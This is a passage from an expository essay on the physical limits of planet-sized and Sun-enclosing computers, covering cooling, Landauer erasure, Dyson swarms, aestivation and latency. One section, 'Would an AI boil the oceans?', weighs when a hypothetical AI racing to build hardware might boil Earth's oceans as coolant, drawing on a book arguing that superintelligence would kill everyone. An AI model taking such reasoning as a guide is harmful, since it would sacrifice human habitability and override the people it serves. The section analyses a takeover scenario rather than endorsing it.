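These figures describe a bare, black, evenly heated ball. Earth has an atmosphere that absorbs much of the infrared radiation leaving the ground and sends some of it back. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, allow for this with a single factor τ, so that

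absorbed sunlight + waste heat = τσT⁴

for each square metre. At today's average surface temperature of 288 K, the ground radiates 390 watts per square metre but only about 238 escape to space, so τ is 0.61. If τ stayed the same, an Earth at 300 K could get rid of only about 2 × 10^16 watts beyond the sunlight it absorbs, a fifth of the figure for a bare planet. A machine with no use for air could remove the atmosphere or put its radiators above it.

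Covering the ground with cooling fins wouldn't help much, because neighbouring fins would mostly radiate into each other. Radiators would have to extend far beyond the planet to shed much more heat.

### Should the machine run hot or cold?

Erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures, which seems to favour a cold computer. But a cold surface also radiates far less. If the machine has plenty of power and erases bits at the Landauer limit, cooling sets the number it can erase per second:

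N = σAT⁴ / (kT ln 2) = σAT³ / (k ln 2).

The maximum rate at which a computer cooled by radiation can erase bits rises with the cube of its temperature. For a ball with Earth's surface area, it is 8 × 10^37 bits per second at 300 K and 1.4 × 10^41 at 3,600 K.

If the machine has more cooling than it needs and a fixed power supply P, the rate is

N = P / (kT ln 2),

which rises as the machine gets colder. The best temperature is the one at which the two formulas agree, where the radiators can just get rid of the available power. For Earth's surface and the sunlight it now absorbs, that temperature is 255 K. To benefit from running colder, the machine needs larger radiators, and the area grows quickly. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits it can erase per joule but requires sixteen times the area.

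For a machine with a fixed stock of fuel, greater speed means less total output. At 3,600 K it could erase bits 1,728 times as fast as at 300 K, but it would erase only a twelfth as many before the fuel ran out.

Sandberg compares planet-sized computers at 3,600 K and 3 K and finds that the cold one can perform about 1,200 times as many erasures per cubic metre, assuming both give off between one and ten watts per cubic metre. An Earth-sized ball at 3,600 K can radiate that much from its surface, but one at 3 K could radiate only 2 × 10^-12 watts per cubic metre, and it would absorb two-thirds as much from the faint radiation that fills space. If both computers have to cool themselves from their own surfaces, the hot one can perform more than a billion times as many erasures as the cold one.

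Known electronics can't run hot enough to take advantage of this. A World Economic Forum article (2026) on data centres in orbit discusses Elon Musk's idea of raising chip temperatures by 20% in kelvins, or 50 to 70 degrees, which would roughly halve the mass of the radiators. Today's chips wouldn't survive that increase. The article describes an increase of hundreds of degrees as implausible for AI chips, because leakage current and error rates rise exponentially with temperature. A planet at 3,600 K would need an entirely different kind of logic.

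### A layer three centimetres deep

A human brain uses about 20 watts in 1.4 litres, or 1.4 × 10^4 watts per cubic metre. A black surface at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre. A computing layer with the power density of a brain, spread over the whole Earth, would therefore produce as much heat as a 300 K surface can radiate if it were 3.2 centimetres deep.

The layer would contain the equivalent of about 10^16 brains, more than a million for every person alive, but take up only one part in 66 million of Earth's volume. If the planet still absorbed sunlight as it does now, the layer could be at most 1.5 centimetres deep, or about three millimetres under today's atmosphere.

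Most proposed hardware uses more power per unit volume than a brain. Freitas (2000) writes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* that current designs for molecule-sized machines typically need 10^5 to 10^9 watts per cubic metre.

| Hardware | Watts per cubic metre | Depth at 300 K | Depth at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.4 × 10^4 | 3.2 cm | 670 m |
| Quantum-dot logic (Sandberg) | 6.2 × 10^4 | 7 mm | 150 m |
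| Processor at 100 W per cubic centimetre | 10^8 | 5 micrometres | 10 cm |
| Drexler's sugar-cube computer | 10^11 | 5 nanometres | 0.1 mm |

The machine would group its processors together and pump their heat to radiators rather than spread them in a layer five nanometres deep, but the total volume running at any moment would be the same. All of Earth's volume could run at once at 300 K only if its power density averaged 2 × 10^-4 watts per cubic metre, one 66-millionth of the brain's.

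### How large a hot computer can be

The same calculation gives a maximum size for a solid ball of computing material. A ball of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre gives off (4/3)πR³P in total and can radiate 4πR²σT⁴. Setting these equal gives Sandberg's formula:

R = 3σT⁴/P.

At 3,600 K, a ball with a brain's power density could have a radius of up to two kilometres. The limit would be about 470 metres for quantum-dot logic, which computes with electrons confined in tiny specks of material, and 29 centimetres for a processor at 100 watts per cubic centimetre. At 300 K, these limits are about 20,000 times smaller, so the ball with a brain's power density could have a radius of only ten centimetres, making it not much bigger than a human head.

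By this formula, a machine that can run hotter can be much larger. At a fixed power density, the radius grows as T⁴ and the volume as T¹², so doubling the temperature allows 4,096 times as much computing material. For a machine that erases bits at the Landauer limit, the factor falls to 512 because each erasure releases twice the heat at the doubled temperature.

All this assumes that heat reaches the surface freely. In practice the machine needs coolant, and the pipes take up room. Sandberg models this by supposing that each square metre of pipe cross-section can carry X watts. If V is the volume of computing material within a radius R, adding another thin shell gives

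dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

The first term is the area of the new shell, and the second is the part of that area needed for pipes to carry out the heat from everything inside. In a large machine, V grows only as R², so the share of the volume left for computing falls as 1/R.

Sandberg sets X at 100,000 watts per square metre. With quantum-dot logic at full speed, his formula leaves about 0.5% of a ball one kilometre in radius for computing. The post gives a figure several times lower, which doesn't follow from the formula. If the logic produces a thousandth of the heat, the share left for computing rises to 86%.

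In this model, if an Earth-sized computer had a brain's power density, its pipes could cool a volume of hardware equal to a layer seven metres deep across the planet's surface. That hardware would produce more than 200 times the heat that the surface can radiate at 300 K, so plumbing would become the limit only if the machine had radiators with more than 200 times Earth's surface area. Very cold machines are harder to cool with pipes because most substances store very little heat near absolute zero and few remain fluid. Sandberg considers superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction, and quotes a heat flow of about 1.2 watts per square centimetre along a one-metre pipe.

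### What the rest of the planet could do

If a thin layer uses all the available cooling, the remaining matter has to do something that produces very little heat, such as storing data. At a thousand atoms per bit, Earth's mass could hold roughly 1.3 × 10^47 bits, and keeping a bit in a deep energy well takes almost no power. But at 300 K, the cooling limit would allow the machine to overwrite this memory only about once every 50 years. The memory would work as an archive, alongside a much smaller one for calculations in progress.

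Slow reversible computing is a better reason to build a planet-sized computer. Sandberg assumes that the heat from reversible logic is proportional to the square of its speed, so running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold. At 3,600 K, this increases the radius of the largest quantum-dot ball from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger ball contains a billion times as much material and performs about 30 million times as many operations per second.

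Earth can't grow like that, but extra material still helps when total power is fixed. A hundred processors running at a tenth of full speed use no more power than one running at full speed, but they do ten times as much work. In general, output grows with the square root of the number of processors.

Absorbed sunlight could run only 1.2 trillion of Drexler's sugar-cube computers at full speed, but Earth has room for 10^27. If friction were their only loss, and the power lost to it fell with the square of speed, as Sandberg assumes, the same sunlight could run all 10^27 at a thirty-millionth of full speed. Together they would perform about 3 × 10^40 instructions per second, compared with 10^33 for the 1.2 trillion at full speed. So for this kind of machine, more matter still increases computation long after power and cooling have reached their limits, although a hundredfold increase in matter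 brings only a tenfold increase in computation.

The 30-million-fold gain is an upper limit that would be hard to approach. Each instruction would use about a thousandth of the Landauer limit, so the machine could erase only about one bit per thousand instructions, including bits erased to correct errors. Any energy loss that doesn't fall as the machine slows down, such as leakage current, would end the gains much earlier. If the cubes have to be diamond, the carbon supply would also limit the gain. Freitas estimates that the crust contains about 10^19 kilograms of carbon, enough for about 3 × 10^21 solid cubes, which would give a gain of about 50,000-fold.

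Most of the planet is also too hot and under too much pressure for molecule-sized machines. Freitas estimates that they could reasonably withstand at most 2,000 K and 100,000 atmospheres, and by his figures Earth exceeds these limits at depths of about 120 and 210 kilometres respectively. Roughly nine-tenths of its volume lies below both depths. The interior contains something like 10^31 joules of heat, which would take about three million years to radiate away from a surface at 300 K if sunlight kept arriving. A surface hot enough to glow would radiate the heat far faster, but the pressure would remain as long as the matter stayed in one ball.

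Some of Earth's matter could form radiators. A sphere of thin panels ten times Earth's radius would have a hundred times its surface area. At one kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh about 5 × 10^16 kilograms, less than a hundred-millionth of Earth's mass. Splitting the planet up would also add surface area, because a thousand small balls have ten times the surface of one large ball with the same total volume. Enough splitting would lead to a swarm of machines around the Sun.

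### Sunlight, fission and fusion

Solar power on Earth runs out well before cooling does. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, which estimates how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, gives about 6 × 10^15 watts for solar panels on all of Earth's land. That is 300 times what humanity uses today but only a twentieth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even if Earth were black and had no atmosphere, absorbing all the incoming sunlight would only heat it to about 280 K, so a machine able to work at 300 K could radiate away more heat than the sunlight supplies.

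Some elements could run short even though matter overall would not. Panels and power lines on that scale would need about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources are 1.5 billion. The design also needs 18 million tonnes of caesium, roughly a hundred times known reserves. Other designs could avoid caesium, and because the shortage is of easily mined ore, a machine able to process ordinary rock could extract metals from much poorer sources.

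Fuels are different because they are stocks that can be used up. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists the energy in Earth's main reserves. The table compares some of its figures with the 1.1 × 10^17 watts that a bare Earth at 300 K could radiate in addition to the sunlight it absorbs.

| Fuel | Energy (joules) | Time to use it up at 1.1 × 10^17 W |
|---|---|---|
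| Coal, oil and gas | 6.4 × 10^23 | 2 months |
| Known uranium, used as reactors use it today | 5.6 × 10^21 | 14 hours |
| Known uranium, completely split | 9 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| All uranium in the mantle and crust | 7 × 10^30 | 2 million years |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10^31 | 4 million years |

The two rows between today's reactors and deuterium are rough calculations. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium releases about 8 × 10^13 joules, and rock in the mantle and crust averages about 20 parts per billion uranium. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, and fusing it into helium releases about four times as much energy per kilogram as splitting uranium.

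Fossil fuels and known uranium ores would therefore hardly affect the outcome. A machine limited to those and sunlight would always be short of power. If it could fuse deuterium on a huge scale or extract uranium from ordinary rock, it would have fuel for millions of years, and cooling would become the tightest limit. A hotter machine would use up its fuel much sooner. At 3,600 K, the oceans' deuterium would last only about a century.

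### Waste heat on an inhabited planet

Heat would endanger people long before a computer reached these limits. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. This direct heating is negligible at present compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that Balbi and Lingam give for the extra greenhouse effect people have caused. They then ask what happens if direct heating keeps growing.

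They use an energy balance to calculate how much a given amount of waste heat would warm Earth, and they consider two thresholds. The first is 6 K of warming, which one set of ecological models suggests could cause a collapse of biodiversity. The second is 42 K, which would bring Earth to about 330 K, where a "moist greenhouse" can begin and the planet can gradually lose its water. They also discuss warming of 12 K, which could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

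| Warming | Waste heat needed (watts) | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 1.0 × 10^16 | 500 |
| 12 K | 2.2 × 10^16 | 1,000 |
| 42 K | 8.8 × 10^16 | 4,300 |

The real thresholds are probably lower. Balbi and Lingam keep the atmosphere fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Freitas's older book, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the most heat from technology that Earth could tolerate at about 10^15 watts and mentions climatologists' speculation that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 10^15 watts would directly warm the planet by only 0.6 K, so the book's limit depends on other effects amplifying the warming.

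Solar power adds less heat than fuel does for the same useful energy. It warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected, which comes to at most 30% of the power produced. But capturing all the sunlight would mean making the whole planet black. With today's atmosphere, the same equation gives about 27 K of warming for a black planet, which exceeds the 12 K threshold even if no fuel is burned.

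Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth if that growth is a steady 1% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth to 373 K in 1,000 years at 1% annual growth, 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%. The power use of data centres has grown by roughly 15% a year over the last five years.

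The 67-year figure is a poor forecast because it applies the 15% growth rate to the whole world's energy use from the start, though Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share at only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. If AI's own consumption grew at 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to reach present world energy use, and the 67 years would begin then. They also start from 255 K, the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 288 K shortens the time to boiling by only five years, because the growth is exponential.

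Reaching boiling point also requires fuel. In the calculation that has Earth boiling after 67 years, energy demand passes the total sunlight reaching the planet about six years earlier, so a world running on sunlight would have stopped growing by then. David Rosenthal's blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that 67 years is an upper bound, since Earth becomes uninhabitable for humans well below 373 K. With growth of 15% a year from the present total, the 12 K threshold would arrive after about 46 years.

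### Would an AI boil the oceans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The book's story ends with a machine pushing technology close to its physical limits. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists the technologies in that chapter, including "boiling the oceans as coolant". The page describes the exact technologies as speculative and gives no figures for ocean cooling, but refers readers to Freitas's paper.

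Boiling away all the oceans would take 3.6 × 10^27 joules. Freitas puts their mass at 1.36 × 10^21 kilograms, and each kilogram of water takes about 0.4 million joules to warm from 4 °C to 100 °C and another 2.3 million to turn into steam. Known fossil fuels could supply less than a five-thousandth of the total. The deuterium in the oceans contains about 4,400 times the energy needed, so a machine with large-scale fusion could boil them away.

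The oceans, though, are a small heat sink. A machine producing as much heat as a bare Earth at 373 K would radiate, beyond absorbed sunlight, would boil them away in about 260 years. A machine as powerful as the 3,600 K planet would do so in nine days. The steam would still contain the heat, which the machine would then have to remove from the planet.

The steam would also make cooling harder. At 373 K, only about the top ten metres of water could evaporate before the weight of the steam stopped the rest from boiling, so emptying the oceans would require temperatures above 600 K. A planet wrapped in thick steam radiates only about 300 watts per square metre until its surface is hot enough to glow. For the whole Earth, that is about 1.5 × 10^17 watts, only slightly more than the sunlight it now absorbs. The machine would therefore need radiators above the steam.

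Throwing the water into space would remove the heat, but lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes 63 million joules, more than twenty times the heat the steam carries. If the launching machinery wasted even 5% of its energy as heat, it would warm the planet more than the departing steam cooled it.

Ocean water is much more useful for carrying heat from processors to radiators in a closed loop than for absorbing heat by boiling. The radiators then determine how much the machine can compute.

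An AI in a hurry might still boil the oceans. If it used energy at a million times the world's present rate, they could absorb the heat for nearly six years, and in that time it could build far more hardware than if it were cooled by radiation alone. Boiling them would make sense only if a few years' head start mattered a great deal and the AI couldn't move its machines off the planet quickly. The case for moving machines to orbit is already fairly good with ordinary chips. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that radiative cooling there is manageable and could be cheaper than cooling on Earth.

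## How much more could a computer built around the Sun do?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 2.2 billion times as much as reaches Earth. A machine that captured all of it and worked at the Landauer limit could erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second at 300 K, compared with 4 × 10^37 for one running on the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Scharf and Witkowski calculate a slightly lower maximum, about 10^47, because they assume that only 90% of the power does useful work.

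Spreading matter around the Sun also eases the cooling limit, because a thin sheet's radiating area grows in proportion to its collecting area. A sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, 550 million times Earth's surface. Earth's matter, spread evenly over it, would weigh 21 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of silicon nine millimetres thick. Each square metre would receive 1,361 watts, or 64 watts per kilogram, so all the planet's matter could run at over four times the power density of a human brain. On an intact Earth at 300 K, a layer with a brain's power density could be at most 3.2 centimetres deep.

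The sheet would settle at 394 K, because any heat it radiated inwards would land on the far side of the sphere, so all the power would have to leave through the outer surface. To stay at 300 K, the sphere would need a radius of 1.7 AU, which is beyond the orbit of Mars. Earth's matter spread over that sphere would weigh about seven kilograms per square metre.

Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10^32 joules. A finished sphere around the Sun would collect that much energy in about a week, but the sunlight Earth absorbs would take 66 million years to supply it. A builder would therefore do better to start with smaller bodies.

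### Dyson's swarm

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might surround its star with artificial habitats, and that astronomers could look for the infrared glow of their waste heat. Such a structure became known as a Dyson sphere. A rigid shell would be unstable, so in practice a Dyson sphere would be a swarm of satellites, each with a collector facing the star and a radiator facing away. Dyson later described ways to take planets apart for building material. He called these methods "crude and clumsy" and offered them only as proof that the project is physically possible. So far, the solar panels in Earth orbit cover roughly 0.1 square kilometres and block about one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023).

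The mass of a swarm depends on its purpose. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) assumes that habitats would weigh about a tonne per square metre, like the wall of a building, and estimates that enclosing the Sun with them would take 60 Earth masses. Solar collectors could be far lighter, and Mercury alone has enough mass to cover a sphere at 1 AU with 1.2 kilograms per square metre.

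### Bradbury's nested shells

Robert Bradbury estimated that a single shell of computers around the Sun would use about 30% of its power, while a Matrioshka brain might use 80–90%.

Only the innermost shell runs on sunlight, while the others, each cooler than the last, run on waste heat. *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999) places each shell as close to the Sun as its material can withstand, which keeps signal paths short. The materials it lists include titanium carbide, diamond, silicon and high-temperature superconductors, so the design could use many of the solar system's elements. The outermost shell radiates at close to the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space at 2.7 K.

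Once the temperatures are steady, each shell gives off as much power as it takes in, so all 3.8 × 10^26 watts pass through every shell. An ideal engine that takes in heat at temperature T_in and releases waste heat at T can turn a fraction 1 − T/T_in of that power into work. The table applies this rule and Wright's formula for erasing bits to five shells at his example temperatures.

| Shell | Distance from the Sun | Work, as a share of the Sun's output | Bits erased per second at the Landauer limit |
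|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.155 AU | 83% | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 70% | 1.2 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 15.5 AU | 67% | 3.6 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 172 AU | 70% | 1.2 × 10^48 |
| 10 K | 1,550 AU | 67% | 3.6 × 10^48 |
| All five together | | 356% | 5.3 × 10^48 |
| The 10 K shell alone | 1,550 AU | 99.8% | 5.3 × 10^48 |

The work can add up to more than 100% because each shell's work turns back into heat, which the next shell uses. But at the Landauer limit, the outermost shell alone could erase as many bits as all five together.

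### Wright's analysis

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, studied the most a Dyson sphere could do, whatever its technology. He treats the swarm as a thin shell at a single distance and assumes that it radiates everything it receives. It must do so in the long run, because storing the Sun's output would soon heat it enough to destroy it. He also assumes that no shell sends heat back towards the Sun. In principle, devices called optical circulators could ensure this, because they send light that enters one port out through a second, and light that enters the second out through a third.

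For a shell at temperature T that takes in power L as radiation at temperature T_in, his limit on the number of bits erased per second is

r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T_in).

The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a solid or liquid at the same temperature. A single shell at 300 K could therefore erase up to 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second, a little more than the simple calculation gives.

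When one shell feeds another, the first shell's 1/T cancels the second shell's 1/T_in. The total computation then depends only on the temperatures of the Sun and the outermost shell, so inner shells add nothing. With imperfect engines, they reduce the total. Wright also considers engines whose efficiency is at most 1 − √(T/T_in), a common estimate for heat engines running at full power. With these engines, adding a 1,000 K shell inside a 300 K shell would reduce the total by 19%.

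Nested shells help computers that use a fixed amount of energy per operation, well above the Landauer limit. The number of operations these computers can perform is proportional to the total work available, and five shells provide 3.6 times as much work as one. Wright calculates that even infinitely many shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would provide only 5.4 times the Sun's output. Extra shells also need much more material. Adding a 300 K shell outside a 1,000 K one less than doubles the work, but the outer shell has 123 times the area of the inner one.

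The limit for a single shell at 300 K is about 95%, or 77% with the less efficient engines, so Bradbury's 30% is not a physical limit. His figure could still be realistic for a particular kind of hardware, and most known hardware uses far more energy than the Landauer limit, so Wright's result doesn't rule out a Matrioshka brain as a practical design.

### The best use of a limited mass

Larger shells are colder and can erase more bits per joule, but the gains are small. For a large complete shell of fixed thickness, the erasure rate grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass.

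Thinner collectors would allow a larger, cooler sphere, just as more mass would. If they weighed one kilogram per square metre instead of 21, Earth's matter could form a sphere at 4.6 AU with a temperature of 184 K, but it would erase bits only 2.2 times as fast as the sphere at 1 AU. A 1,000 K shell of the same thin material would need about a tenth of the Moon's mass and would erase bits about a third as fast as the sphere at 1 AU, which uses the whole Earth.

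Wright concludes that small, hot structures make the best use of mass. If there is too little material to surround the star, the best place for it is extremely close to the star, perhaps where it is about to melt, because the stronger light more than makes up for the lower efficiency of running hot. Known electronics would fail at much lower temperatures, so in practice the choice of hardware would set the temperature.

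A real swarm would perform somewhat worse than a shell, because satellites in random orbits sometimes block each other's light. If their total area equals that of the sphere they orbit on, they catch 63% of the light. For computing, Wright finds they should move in to about 70% of that sphere's radius, where they catch 87%. By his formula, a swarm with enough area to cover a sphere at 1 AU would then erase bits nearly three-quarters as fast as a solid shell.

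Extra matter helps a reversible computer more than one that erases bits. If friction were the only loss in Drexler's sugar-cube computers, the Sun's output could run 10^27 of them, roughly as many as would fit in Earth's volume, at about a five-hundredth of full speed. Together they would perform 2 × 10^45 instructions per second, compared with 4 × 10^42 for the much smaller number that the Sun could run at full speed. Computing output in this case grows with the square root of the mass rather than the fourth root, and each instruction still uses about 70 times the Landauer limit. Wright's conclusion about mass therefore applies much less to machines that lose their energy to friction than to machines that spend it erasing bits.

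### A structure at 3 K

At 3 K, a computer using the Sun's entire output could erase at most 1.3 × 10^49 bits per second under the Landauer limit, a hundred times as many as at 300 K.

A surface at 3 K would absorb background radiation equal to about two-thirds of the heat it gives off, leaving only a third of its cooling capacity for the Sun's power. To radiate the Sun's output, a sphere at this temperature would need a radius of about half a light-year, a thousand times the distance to Neptune, and a signal would take about a year to cross it. Spread over the sphere, Earth's matter would amount to 23 micrograms per square metre. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, weighs more than thirty times as much for the same area.

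Solid sheets may not be necessary. Lacki proposes catching light with tiny antennas, preferably made of carbon nanotubes, which intercept more radiation than expected for their mass. He applies the idea to a whole galaxy obscured by artificial dust and calculates that galaxies contain enough material to make it. But the dust would also have to compute, erase bits and communicate, so 10^49 is much more speculative than 10^47, which panels a few millimetres thick could in principle achieve.

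### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation is cooling as the universe expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources now and save them until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and suggest that it might explain why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

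Even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. In their view, it can do this most cheaply by passing the heat to the coldest surroundings available, which will eventually be the background radiation. As the expansion of the universe approaches a constant exponential rate, the temperature of the background follows

T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht),

where T₀ is its temperature now and H is the expansion rate. The cooling stops at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, after roughly 1.4 trillion years, because an accelerating universe has a horizon that itself gives off faint radiation. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, Earth's mass-energy alone would pay for more computation than burning the whole observable universe now.

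Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve the full gain. Computing produces heat, so the machine has to work extremely slowly to stay that cold. At close to 10^-30 K, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit. Their more realistic version runs at 10^-8 K, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, cooling barely reduces errors, because most come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to climb. At 10^-8 K, the gain over computing at 3 K is about 300 million-fold.

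The plan also requires a civilisation that cares about rewards hundreds of billions of years away, and that can protect its resources and stop its members from using them early. The authors think such a civilisation could pause itself, so the wait would feel like an instant.

They mention that black holes could provide cold without waiting for the universe to cool. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 K and will stay colder than the cosmic background for another 520 billion years. Wei Dai had suggested something similar in the 1999 mailing-list discussion of Matrioshka brains. He objected that the computers under discussion were "polluting everyone else with waste heat" and proposed a cold central computer that would never erase bits itself but send them away to be erased, perhaps around black holes. Bradbury replied that his shells radiate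 only outwards. He found the black-hole idea interesting, but easier in theory than in practice.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Charles Bennett, who showed how to make any program reversible, disputed the physics of the aestivation hypothesis in a 2019 paper with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* argues that the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible for its energy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

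They first built a model in which waiting does help. It has a memory that fills with errors, a store of energy, a machine that erases bits and a background that gradually cools. The store can supply work but can't absorb entropy, so the entropy from erasing N bits has to go into the background. At background temperature T, this takes NkT ln 2 of work, so the machine can erase more bits with the same store of energy once the background has cooled.

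Real resources can absorb entropy. For example, suppose that two blocks of rock are at 400 K and 200 K, and each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which puts the entropy into the colder block. When both blocks reach 300 K, their total entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) = 118 joules per kelvin,

which is enough to erase 1.2 × 10^25 bits. The background plays no part, so waiting a trillion years wouldn't change the number.

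Waiting pays only when nothing but the background is at a different temperature. If a store with heat capacity C has a uniform temperature T_R, it can erase

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits before it cools to the background temperature T. For one of the blocks at 300 K, this is 10^28 bits with the background at 3 K and about a hundred times as many at 0.03 K. Using the block now forfeits almost all of the later gain. Once it has cooled to 3 K, it could follow the background down in small steps, but the bits erased in each step are proportional to the square of the temperature drop. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number and quarters the yield of each one, so with very small steps the total approaches zero.

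Even then, a civilisation needn't stop computing. It could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and put entropy into that radiation. Because the radiation stays under its control, the civilisation could later reverse the transfer, which it couldn't do with heat lost to open space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait while it can still acquire matter or use differences within the matter it controls. The cooling background gives it an extra reason to acquire matter, even matter that is otherwise useless as an energy source.

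The far-future reward remains, at least within this simple model, but their reply shows that careful computing now needn't reduce it. They warn that the model treats the background as infinitely large, and that a more realistic model of the expanding universe could undermine both sides' conclusions.

They also object that error correction isn't the only process that uses up negentropy. Friction per operation falls as the machine slows down, but errors have more time to accumulate. If an operation takes a time t, the negentropy it uses has the form a/t + bt, where a depends on friction and b on the error rate. This is lowest when t = √(a/b). A machine with limited negentropy should therefore run slowly, but that is no reason to delay starting it. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that a civilisation would have to stay fairly active anyway to watch for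 attacks.

The waste heat that a swarm around the Sun radiates into space can't be recovered. But the sunlight would have escaped anyway, so using it doesn't reduce the energy available later. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. An agent able to convert the rest into energy could run a swarm on sunlight for billions of years and still have nearly all of the Sun's mass-energy left.

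## How large can a computer be and still work as one machine?

A swarm of computers orbiting at Earth's distance from the Sun would be 300 million kilometres across. Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross it, and in that time a processor running at three billion steps per second would complete three trillion. It isn't obvious that such a swarm would be one computer rather than many separate ones exchanging messages.

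One way to decide whether a computer works as one machine is to compare its latency L, the time a signal takes to cross it, with t, the time one local step takes. If L/t is about one or less, every part can use the latest results from every other part, and the machine is integrated. If L/t is a million, data from the far side takes a million local steps to arrive, and the part that needs it must do other work or nothing until then.

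### Sandberg's size rule

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a sphere in which a signal travelling at the speed of light can cross the whole machine within one step. A sphere of radius R is 2R across, so 2R/c must be less than t, which gives

R < tc/2.

If the far side also has to send a reply within the step, the limit halves to tc/4.

A computer with nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. With femtosecond steps, which are a million times shorter, the limit is 0.15 micrometres, smaller than most bacteria. Light would take about 43 milliseconds to travel straight through the Earth, so an integrated computer that filled the planet could take about 24 steps per second. Light would take about half as long, on average, to travel between two random points in it. Signals in optical fibre are a third slower than light in a vacuum and have to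 follow the surface, so they take about 100 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth. A spherical computer surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance could take only 87 steps a day.

Slower integrated machines can do more total work. Doubling the step time doubles the allowed radius, which makes room for eight times as many parts, each working half as fast. The machine then performs four times as many operations per second. Its surface area also quadruples, so it can radiate the extra heat.

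Slowing a computer's steps increases the maximum size that cooling allows more than it increases the size that can work as one machine. In Sandberg's example of reversible quantum-dot logic, running at 3% of full speed allows a ball a thousand times wider, but each integrated unit within it can be only about 30 times wider. The larger ball therefore contains some 30,000 times as many separate units.

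### Brains and chips

In a microprocessor with nanosecond steps and signals moving at a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio of signal delay to step time, L/t, is about 0.3. In the human brain, delays range from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times per second, so L/t is between 0.1 and 10. Both ratios are within a factor of 10 of 1, even though nerve signals are millions of times slower than those in a chip.

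*The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) tested a similar rule on the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Rhythms of four to eight cycles per second seem to help combine information across the whole cortex. Nerve signals in the cortex travel at about two metres per second, so at six cycles per second they cover 33 centimetres in one cycle. Flattened into a square, the cortex would be 31 centimetres on each side. The match depends on choosing six cycles per second, because the distance would be 50 centimetres at four and 25 at eight.

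Larger brains partly make up for the extra distance with faster nerve fibres. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Michael Timothy Bennett, 2026) uses published measurements of nerve fibres in 15 primates. Brain mass varied by a factor of 148, but the time a typical fibre would take to carry a signal between the two hemispheres varied by a factor of only 3.4. If all the fibres had the same speed, that factor would be about five.

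### Lloyd's measure of parallelism

Lloyd measures how parallel a computer is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the average time a bit takes to flip. For the ultimate laptop, which is ten centimetres across, this ratio is about 10^10, so nearly all the work has to be done in parallel. A kilogram of ordinary matter of the same width, with each bit flipping 10^15 times per second, would have a ratio of about 300,000. For an Earth-sized ball of such matter, the ratio would be 4 × 10^13.

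Compressing the computer lowers the ratio, but the ratio falls below one only if the computer is a black hole. It is then about 0.2, so every bit can influence every other within roughly one operation.

The ratio also explains why the laptop can tolerate no more than about one error per 10^10 operations. Even if bits could leave at the speed of light, clearing the whole memory would take about one crossing time, during which each bit could flip about 10^10 times.

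### Which tasks tolerate delay?
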